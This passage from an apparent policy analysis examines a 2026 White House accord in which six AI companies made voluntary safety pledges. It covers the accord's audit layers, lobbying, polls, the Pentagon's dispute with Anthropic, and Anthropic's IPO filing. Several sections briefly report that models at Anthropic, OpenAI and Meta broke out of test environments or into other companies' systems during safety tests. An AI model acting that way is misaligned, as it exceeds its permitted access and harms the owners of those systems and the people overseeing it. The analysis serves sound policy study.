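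Citizens in this model don't necessarily lose, because they can see how much the companies have cleaned up and can still fight for a law if they would gain by it. The three economists identify conditions under which everyone ends up better off, partly because nobody spends money on lobbying. They also found that companies reduced releases of toxic chemicals more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation.

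That evidence is encouraging for self-regulation, but it comes from an industry that had to report its pollution to the federal government. Citizens could check whether a factory had cleaned up before deciding whether to campaign. A pledge about AI safety is a promise about future conduct, most of which happens inside the company. It can weaken the case for a law as soon as companies sign it, before anyone knows whether they have kept it.

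### From a state dinner to a signed accord

The 2026 accord took less than a week to produce. In *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, Gold (2026) reported for the news site Semafor that it began with a conversation involving Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which retold Semafor's account, the two discussed concerns about AI regulation. The Speaker largely controls which bills the House votes on, so he is among the people in Washington best able to help or hinder an AI law.

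Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about principles that the companies could take to their next meeting with President Trump. Zuckerberg sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support for it. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, noted that Politico had confirmed the story with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. The sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two newsrooms published much the same account within a day, so it is probably right in outline.

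Zuckerberg had opposed an independent AI regulator in a phone call with Trump in August, according to a Politico report relayed by the Vietnamese news site 24h in *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. The proposed model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit body that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA is a kind of self-regulation, but brokers have to join it and it can fine them. If the report is accurate, Zuckerberg objected to self-regulation with penalties a month before he offered a version without them.

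On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the accord around a White House lunch. Besides Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos, the guests who did not sign included the heads of the chip company AMD and the data company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times. Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices* reported that Apple did not attend. It isn't clear why any of these companies stayed out. They would gain from pre-emption anyway, since non-signatories also don't have to obey a law that Congress doesn't pass. That could tempt a company to leave the pledges to others, but nothing published about the lunch shows that Microsoft or Amazon reasoned this way.

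### Four layers of control and the word "should"

The accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page and has 308 words, by the newsletter AI Central's count. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduced most of the text, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that companies training and deploying frontier models should have.

The first layer is internal controls. A company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine linked this last point to incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that summer, in which their models reached beyond their test environments.

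The other three layers check the first. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

This goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect. Under those, outside testers attacked a model, but no outsider checked the company's own safety procedures. However, the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so a company with weak controls that work as designed could pass the audit. The accord also has no promise like the one made in Seoul to stop developing a model whose risks are too high, and its four layers don't include publishing the auditor's findings.

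In her Bloomberg report *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) drew attention to the word "should" in the accord. The drafters may have chosen that word because the accord recommends the four layers to the whole industry. But it ends with a firmer sentence, in which the signatories state that their own companies are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. The text is therefore both a recommendation to the industry and a promise by six companies, and a company accused of breaking that promise could try to rely on the weaker wording.

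The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They left out penalties and deadlines, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. The 2026 text has one sentence about future legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The 2023 commitments were clearer about this, since the companies promised to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

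Some of the signatories promised little that was new. Eastland noted that several of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised them before. AI Central claimed that every signatory already had all four layers. This is harder to believe, since the companies agreed two months later on dates for putting them in place.

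### The first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). They have 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

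Members of this task force met the six signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
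| External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim to" hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates fix one of the accord's weaknesses, because an observer can now check in January whether a company such as Meta has hired an auditor. They don't change the accord's legal standing. Semafor still called it "nonbinding" after the meeting, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

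The companies are to hire auditors by the end of December but don't need minimum standards until a month later, so an auditor could start work before there are standards to audit against. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets, much as the signatories of the Seoul commitments wrote different safety frameworks.

The board committee's power will depend heavily on who controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace its directors, so a committee there can overrule him only as long as he allows it.

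### What the White House gave in return

Basu's Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the day of the lunch, Trump promised never to "stifle" the growth of AI. He also took the companies' side in their disputes with towns that don't want data centres. According to AP, Trump said the executives had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular".

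Anthropic perhaps had the most to gain from better relations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and Trump had rebuked him on social media earlier in September. After the lunch, Eastland reported, Trump told reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic" and invited him to speak to them. But the two had dined privately two days before the lunch, so relations had begun to improve before Amodei signed anything.

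The White House gained as well. It could respond to a summer of alarming incidents without asking Congress for a law, though it changed its own position to do so. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, had dismissed outside assessments of AI models as "pseudoscience". After the signing, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, the companies were bargaining with an official who did not want the law either, so even a weak promise could satisfy him.

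The meetings also carry a legal risk for the companies. Competitors who agree on common standards can violate antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers noted that plaintiffs had already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to slow development. The plan to meet regularly could give future plaintiffs more support for their claims.

### What the same companies had asked legislators for

On 9 September, three weeks before the accord, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, a much stronger measure than the accord. AI Central reported that OpenAI had also dropped its opposition to safety bills in California, and that Amodei had asked for outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

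AI Central concluded that the accord asks for less than any of its signatories had publicly demanded. This fits OpenAI and Anthropic, but not all six signatories. 24h reported that Huang had rejected calls for a pause and that Zuckerberg wanted each developer to set its own pace instead of coordinating across the industry. The accord is very close to what Zuckerberg wanted, as one would expect if he wrote the first draft. The match suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic moved further from their stated positions than Meta did.

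Congress already had a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led federal framework. Crowell & Moring list internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation among the bill's elements. These correspond closely to the accord's four layers. A member of Congress who opposes the bill can now argue that the companies have already agreed to do what it would require. A supporter can reply that the companies have conceded that the requirements are reasonable, so making them compulsory would do little harm.

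OpenAI's request for national rules may also be self-interested. A federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. A developer facing different rules in California, Illinois and New York might well prefer one national law, even a fairly strict one. To judge how much safety OpenAI was asking for, one would need to know which state rules its preferred federal law would remove.

Political spending is probably a better guide to motives than statements, because it costs money. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a new political group, had more than $100 million to campaign against strict AI regulation. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in his own name. Meta set up its own political groups in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Anthropic, by contrast,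 announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI.

The companies are less evenly matched in conventional lobbying. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, while OpenAI spent less than $2 million. Most of Meta's spending was probably not for AI, because the company also lobbies on many other issues, from privacy to children's use of social media.

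In the earlier example, the companies gained by lowering the chance of a law from 40% to 10%. They can do this by signing a voluntary accord, by funding groups opposed to regulation, or by doing both. Anthropic signed the same accord while paying to make a law more likely. Brockman signed for OpenAI a few weeks after the company had asked for mandatory rules, but he had also helped fund a campaign against strict ones. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, which makes the two positions easier to reconcile, depending on how demanding that framework would be.

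### Meta and xAI in Brussels and Washington

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025 and drafted the American accord fourteen months later. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the company refused because the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it would hold back frontier model development in Europe.

Pre-emption theory offers a simple explanation of the difference. The EU had passed its law before it asked anyone to sign the code, so signing could not pre-empt it. Signing offered only an easier way to show compliance, and Meta evidently decided that this did not justify the code's demands. The United States had no federal law, and a modest promise might help to keep it that way. Meta had also signed the 2023 commitments and the Seoul commitments, which no regulator enforced.

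This can't be the full explanation, because the two texts differ in many other ways. Independent experts drafted the European code in a process run by the European Commission, and it contains detailed measures on copyright and documentation as well as safety. The accord is 308 words long and doesn't cover copyright. A company might reject the code and accept the accord for reasons unrelated to pre-emption. Circumstances had also changed. By the time Zuckerberg circulated his draft, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

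xAI's choices help a little. When it accepted only the code's safety chapter, it complained that the copyright provisions were over-reach and that other parts would harm innovation. It then signed the 2026 accord, which is all about safety. This looks like a company that will sign safety promises but not rules about its training data. In xAI's case the legal backing of the European code was evidently not a decisive objection, since the safety chapter has the same backing as the rest.

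Meta could have signed only the safety chapter, as xAI did. It rejected all three chapters, so copyright is less likely to have been its only objection. Kaplan's complaint about going beyond the law better explains the refusal, as does the idea that Meta prefers promises that no regulator can interpret.

### A step towards a law or a way round one?

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Amodei also called it only a start. The sentence on codification supports this view, and there is some precedent. After developers promised safety frameworks in Seoul, California passed a law that requires large developers to publish such frameworks. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said after the signing that Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety. If it does, companies that already have auditors and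 board committees will be able to show legislators which requirements work.

Critics see signing as a way for companies to avoid a law. Eastland wrote in her news report that the accord "seeks to sidestep new government rules". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. The accord reportedly began in a conversation about regulation with the Speaker of the House, which fits the critics' view. Congress also passed no general law on AI safety in the three years after the 2023 commitments, but this is weaker evidence because Congress has passed few major technology laws, with or without voluntary promises.

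The companies can reply that they did not ask Congress to stop. Their text leaves room for legislation, and two of the six had asked for binding rules that same month. Zuckerberg's defence was that the controls and audits should give people "more confidence" in the technology. In the pre-emption model, though, extra confidence makes citizens less likely to campaign for a law. A company would make the same statement whether it honestly wanted to reassure the public or planned to avoid regulation.

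The accord hasn't stopped states from legislating, if that was its aim. California enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois already requires safety audits. A voluntary promise made in Washington gave neither state an obvious reason to hold back. Self-regulation is more likely to prevent legislation in Congress, where a bill needs far more support and it is easier to argue for waiting.

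Even there, the threat of legislation has grown. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Democrats then swept the November midterm elections, according to Fortune. A month later, the companies agreed to the deadlines they had left out in September. Segerson and Miceli would predict this, since companies should be willing to promise more when a law is more likely. But this is only one case, and the task force may simply have needed two months to arrange a meeting.

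Both readings can be true, because six companies can sign the same accord for different reasons. The first is more plausible for Anthropic, given its political donations, and the second for Meta, given its refusal in Brussels, its political groups and Zuckerberg's reported opposition to a FINRA-style regulator. A signatory that wanted the accord to lead to a law could now support the FRONTIER Act or propose a better bill, and whether it does so will be better evidence of its reasons than anything it said outside the White House.

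### Does the accord keep out smaller rivals?

Some critics think the large developers want a law, as long as they can easily obey it. Economists call the general strategy "raising rivals' costs", after a 1983 article by Steven Salop and David Scheffman. A rule that raises costs for every company in an industry can still benefit the largest ones if it hurts their competitors more. Suppose the required internal team, auditor and board committee cost $10 million a year. A developer with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would have to spend half.

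AI Central applied this argument to the accord. If Congress turns the four layers into law, it reasoned, the six signatories will have written the rules and complied with them in advance, while smaller developers and those that publish their models' weights will have to build everything from scratch. It also reported that Ferguson, the FTC chairman, had called the developers' safety campaign a moat, meant to lock out competitors through the cost of compliance. According to 24h, Vice-President JD Vance similarly warned that calls for regulation could be a "Trojan horse" for companies that would profit from it.

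The charge is more serious coming from Ferguson than from a newsletter because he leads the FTC's investigation of the industry and helps run the task force implementing the accord. He seems to suspect the companies of wanting rules as a barrier, but he is also helping them develop standards that Congress could later turn into rules.

Anthropic faced a similar accusation in October 2025, when Sacks said it was seeking to capture its regulators. Amodei replied that the Californian safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer for that law, because a revenue threshold removes most of the burden from start-ups, and a company that wanted protection from new competitors would have little reason to support one. Huang's answer at the White House was more general. He said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict" and that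 companies earn trust through safety, but he didn't address who pays.

The accord has no such threshold. Most of its text concerns companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Hardly any small companies train one, and any that can afford to could also pay for an auditor. But lawyers at Crowell & Moring noted that many more companies deploy frontier models than train them, and that it is unclear whether the deployers will adopt the accord. A law that copied the accord's wording without an exemption could require small businesses that only build products on someone else's model to set up board committees and undergo outside audits.

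Smaller developers had made related complaints about an arrangement the White House and leading companies agreed in August 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reported that under it, developers could voluntarily give the government a frontier model for up to 30 days of tests before release. The administration kept the framework private, including the thresholds for which models it covers and the list of "trusted partners" who get early access to the most powerful ones. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

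The arrangement apparently leaves out models with published weights, and people in the industry disagreed about whom this helps. Some thought it would favour companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles before a release. Others expected customers to prefer models that had passed through the government's tests, so a developer outside the scheme would lose business even without a ban. Both effects are possible, and until the administration publishes the framework, a small developer can't tell whether its next model qualifies.

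The August meeting is better evidence for the barrier argument than the accord is. The companies that attended learned the rules of a government scheme that their competitors could not read, while anyone can read the accord and copy its four layers. The accord would become a barrier only if Congress turned it into law without exempting small companies, the step Meta seems least keen on. Until then, it will affect a start-up only if customers begin to ask for the same audits.

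## Do customers and investors reward a safety pledge?

In the earlier worked example, a company gained 10 if outsiders believed it was responsible. Governments can provide part of that reward by holding off on a law. Customers, investors and staff can provide only money and labour, and they differ in how much they know about a developer.

| Audience | What it can observe | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
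| Consumers | The product, the news and whatever the company publishes | Subscriptions and attention |
| Business buyers | The same, plus audit reports and answers to their questions | Contracts, usually at renewal |
| Government buyers | The same, plus results of their own tests | Contracts, and sometimes other firms' permission to use the product |
| Investors | Accounts, listed risks and managers' briefings | Capital, and votes if their shares carry them |
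| Staff | Tests, deadlines and arguments inside the company | Their work, and their silence about what they have seen |

### What people tell pollsters

Americans say they want safer AI. In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. When asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of other countries. More people thought a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing (55%) than a bad thing (13%). The margin of error was three percentage points, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll*.

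At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University published a poll about the coming elections. Nearly three-quarters of the voters polled were more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Tim Malloy, an analyst at Quinnipiac, described the choice as between a candidate who wants guardrails and to "slow it down a bit" and one who wants to press ahead. Some of the support may therefore have been for slowing down rather than for guardrails.

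Both polls are about public policy, and people can want Congress to restrain OpenAI while they go on paying for ChatGPT. Cancelling one subscription makes AI no safer, and the subscriber loses a useful tool. Similarly, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of the 1,397 adults in that survey thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Public pressure for safety is more likely to reach the companies through politicians than through customers. Eastland connected Trump's new openness to safety measures with the November elections.

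People seem to like the idea of companies agreeing on rules, but they doubt the companies' motives. Gallup found that 53% of Americans thought AI companies should work together on a shared set of rules, while only 16% would let each company create its own. That favors shared pledges over unilateral commitments, though respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, since 54% also wanted the government to make rules. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% of 1,690 adults surveyed in July 2026 thought regulations drafted by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

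Reuters and Ipsos polled again in the six days after the companies signed the 2026 accord. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all. Some 62% said AI could get out of control and endanger humanity, about the same share as in August 2025. The accord evidently hadn't reassured many people, although many may not have heard of it yet.

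None of these polls isolates the effect of a pledge, because none compared reactions to a company that had signed one with reactions to a company that had not. A conjoint experiment could do this. Researchers would show buyers pairs of AI products that differ at random in price, accuracy and whether the supplier has signed a pledge, and ask which they would choose. With enough choices, the researchers could estimate how much more people would pay for the signature. They could then replace the signature with an outside auditor's certificate and see whether people would pay more for that. But the experiment would measure only hypothetical purchases, and the polls suggest that what people say about AI is a poor guide to whether they use it.

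### What business buyers pay for

A business that puts customer records into an AI system has good reasons to ask about safety, and it can ask for more than a signed pledge. Large companies routinely require software suppliers to provide independent security audits. A developer can also have an outside auditor certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate means that someone outside the company has checked its procedures, but it doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

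The kind of safety buyers want may overlap very little with the kind developers pledge. A bank wants a model that doesn't leak its data or make up figures, because those failures would hurt the bank. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims will probably have no connection to the bank. A selfish buyer would pay only for the first kind of safety. The main testing promises in the 2023 and Seoul commitments concern the second kind.

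Some safeguards make a product worse for ordinary customers. A picture caption in Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of American AI policy, refers to a strong user backlash against the extensive restrictions on a new Anthropic model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic's growth had slowed that summer because customers disliked several of its models, worried about how long it kept data from another model, and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one commentator's interpretation, but a market that mainly rewarded caution would be unlikely to behave this way.

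### OpenAI's revenue after the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and the story was in the news for weeks. OpenAI's revenue apparently kept growing. The Business Times reported in August that OpenAI's annualised revenue, or run rate (a recent period's sales projected over a full year), had passed $40 billion. In October one unnamed source told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a figure of $50 billion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment.

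Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, had already reported nearly $70 billion in September, but the source quoted in October did not expect OpenAI to reach that level until the end of the year. Either one figure is wrong or they measure different things, so the growth is more certain than its size.

OpenAI's sales growth doesn't show that customers don't care about safety, because sales might have grown more without the incidents. People outside the company can't observe how many sales it lost. If sales would otherwise have risen from $40 billion to $55 billion, for example, a rise to $50 billion would mean the incidents had cost the company $5 billion in sales.

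Other things changed at the same time. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and told investors that growth had accelerated afterwards. It also cut the prices of its cheaper models and said this had increased usage. Many business customers can't leave before their contracts end, and any who wanted to leave in August would have found that Anthropic had just disclosed break-ins by its own models. If all the leading suppliers have similar problems, even a very worried customer has little reason to switch.

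Anthropic's figures are firmer, because the company published them itself, but they are no easier to interpret. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reported revenue of about $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second. The nine-month total of $33.24 billion implies roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.5 billion in the second. Quarterly growth fell from about 140% to 47% in the quarter in which Anthropic disclosed the break-ins. This slowdown may not mean that customers punished the company, because OpenAI, whose incident was larger, seems to have grown faster after its own.

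### How the Pentagon penalised a supplier's restrictions

There is much clearer evidence that one large customer punished a developer for its safety rules. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government users. That September it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic said in a later court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

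The talks broke down in February 2026. Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, accused the company of endangering national security. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, Texas Public Radio reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 4 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

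A supply-chain designation ends one customer's purchases and also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warned in November that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models faced legal risk and disruption. One buyer could therefore make the product less attractive to others that had no objection to the restrictions.

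The two courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, denied the company notice and a hearing, and exceeded its legal authority, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but objected to the much broader penalties it had imposed. She also pointed out that, days before calling the company a threat, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to make it supply the technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

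A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term that officials considered essential, not because it supported regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she argued that Congress wrote the statute to protect against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its product.

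Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government since 2018.

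Part of the majority's reasoning gives companies a reason not to make their promises credible. Katsas thought the Pentagon had reason to worry because Anthropic was able and willing to enforce its restrictions by training them into the model. The military would have had less to fear from restrictions that existed only on paper. Customers who like a restriction will pay more for it if it is credible, but credibility will also lead those who dislike it to punish the supplier more.

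The two restrictions were Anthropic's own, since none of the shared pledges rules out surveillance or autonomous weapons. That made them easier for the Pentagon to resist, because it had other suppliers. By May it had agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to use their technology on its classified networks. If all the leading developers had promised to refuse the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept the restrictions, do without the best models or try to compel someone to supply them. This is probably the best commercial argument for making such promises jointly.

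The government has since built its preference into its purchasing rules. In June Trump signed a memorandum requiring national security contracts to bar suppliers from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system without federal knowledge and approval. According to the Fudan analysis, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, links this clause directly to the Anthropic dispute. Such a contract could conflict with a safety framework, for instance if a developer discovered a dangerous ability after delivery and wanted to withdraw the model. The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, so the government does want a kind of safety, but under its own control.

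Even this customer made exceptions for a product it needed. The National Security Agency, which carries out electronic spying and defends government systems, was still using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in June for its ability to find security flaws, according to reporting cited by Fudan. The dispute also did not visibly damage Anthropic's sales elsewhere, since its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Some customers may have admired the refusal, but most accounts of the growth credit Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

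### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list of risks takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which listed that June, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

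A long list of risks does not by itself show that a company is being candid. Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. They do so partly to protect themselves, since investors will find it harder to sue over a danger the company described in advance.

Anthropic cautioned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted, and that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. If that is right, a careful company gets only part of the benefit of its care, because customers and politicians will also blame it for rivals' accidents, and a careless company suffers only part of the damage from its own. Companies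 in this position have more reason to want their rivals to keep a shared pledge than to keep it themselves.

Anthropic also warned investors that the Pentagon dispute over its restrictions could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the courts decide, and that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company played down how much it would give up for safety. It confirmed that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it would slow development only if the rest of the industry slowed down too.

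Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its original range of $70 to $78, and they closed their first day, 19 November, at about $97. These prices are weak evidence of what investors think of safety. The Paypers reported that investors had lowered their valuations after a briefing on the company's finances and again after a fall in technology shares. An analyst quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) thought that some buyers didn't want to miss a rare opportunity. The same article gave an estimate that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Such funds buy whatever is in an index, whether or not a company keeps its promises.

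### Does a listing raise the price of a broken promise?

Going public can make breaking a safety pledge much more expensive. At the end of its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, counting only shares already issued, so a 1% fall in its share price would cost shareholders about $13 billion. Investors who buy in an offering can also sue if the company's filing contained a materially false statement. If Anthropic had no real plan to admit the evaluators it described, the description would be more serious in a filing than in a blog post.

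Shareholder lawsuits are a limited deterrent to breaking a safety pledge. Shareholders sue to recover money they have lost, and a company may make them richer by breaking a pledge so that it can release a profitable model sooner. They will have a complaint only if outsiders discover the breach and the share price falls. Vague promises are also hard to sue over, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague. And shareholders can't lose more than they have invested, so their losses could be much smaller than the damage from a catastrophe, which Anthropic has warned might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

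In the worked example, a stock market listing raises *D*, the damage from a discovered breach, but raises *p*, the chance of discovery, much less. Listed companies must have their financial statements audited, but not their claims about dangerous capabilities. A listing may also raise *V*, the value of seeming responsible, if that reputation supports the share price. The careless company would then have more to gain by signing the pledge.

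The effect should also be smaller at Alphabet and Meta, because their advertising income is so large that a broken AI pledge would have to do a great deal of damage before investors noticed. OpenAI has no comparable income, but it may not go public until 2027.

Investors who are unhappy with Anthropic can sell, but they can't easily change how it behaves. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders, through a special class of share, will largely run the company for as long as they stay.

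### Staff as an audience

Staff are the only audience for a safety pledge that can compare it with what the company does. They are also hard to replace, and a researcher who leaves one developer can often get a job at another. A reputation for responsibility might therefore help a company more in hiring than in sales. The best test would be whether people accept fewer job offers from a company after it breaks a pledge, but companies keep those figures private.

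Resignations are easier to see. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he believed it wasn't behaving responsibly. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and NDTV reported that he left before the shares he had been promised became his. Giving up that money makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But his fear was about where the technology was heading, so his departure is weak evidence about whether Anthropic keeps its promises better or worse than its rivals.

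Staff can also put pressure on a company without leaving it. A staff letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and committed Anthropic in it to admitting outside evaluators. The similar titles don't prove that the letter changed his mind. If it did, the staff got one concrete measure, but a slowdown still depended on Anthropic's competitors.

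Employees also notice what other developers do. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, even though OpenAI had taken a Pentagon deal just after Anthropic lost its own. A company that keeps an unpopular restriction may lose a customer but gain respect among people it wants to hire. If any of the staff who filed the brief later moved to Anthropic, that would be stronger evidence of a hiring benefit than the brief itself.

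The listing could make staff more or less independent. It turned thousands of current and former Anthropic employees into millionaires on paper, and people with that much money can afford to resign. But until they sell their shares, they lose money whenever the company gives up revenue for safety. This matters more at Anthropic than elsewhere because its employees have some formal power. According to Mowshowitz, they and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to hold the company to its mission.

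## Have the signatories done what they promised?

The signatories have only partly done what they promised, as far as outsiders can tell. The most thorough check of the 2023 commitments found public evidence for just over half of what the signatories had promised. The large American developers that signed the Seoul commitments have published safety frameworks, but two other signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, still had none in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. Critics have also accused several companies of breaking specific promises. Most of those disputes are as much about what the promise required as about what the company did.

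### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues asked their 30 yes-or-no questions about each of the 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if they found something it had published by 31 December 2024 showing that it had done that part of a promise. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company largely controlled the evidence about itself. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship.

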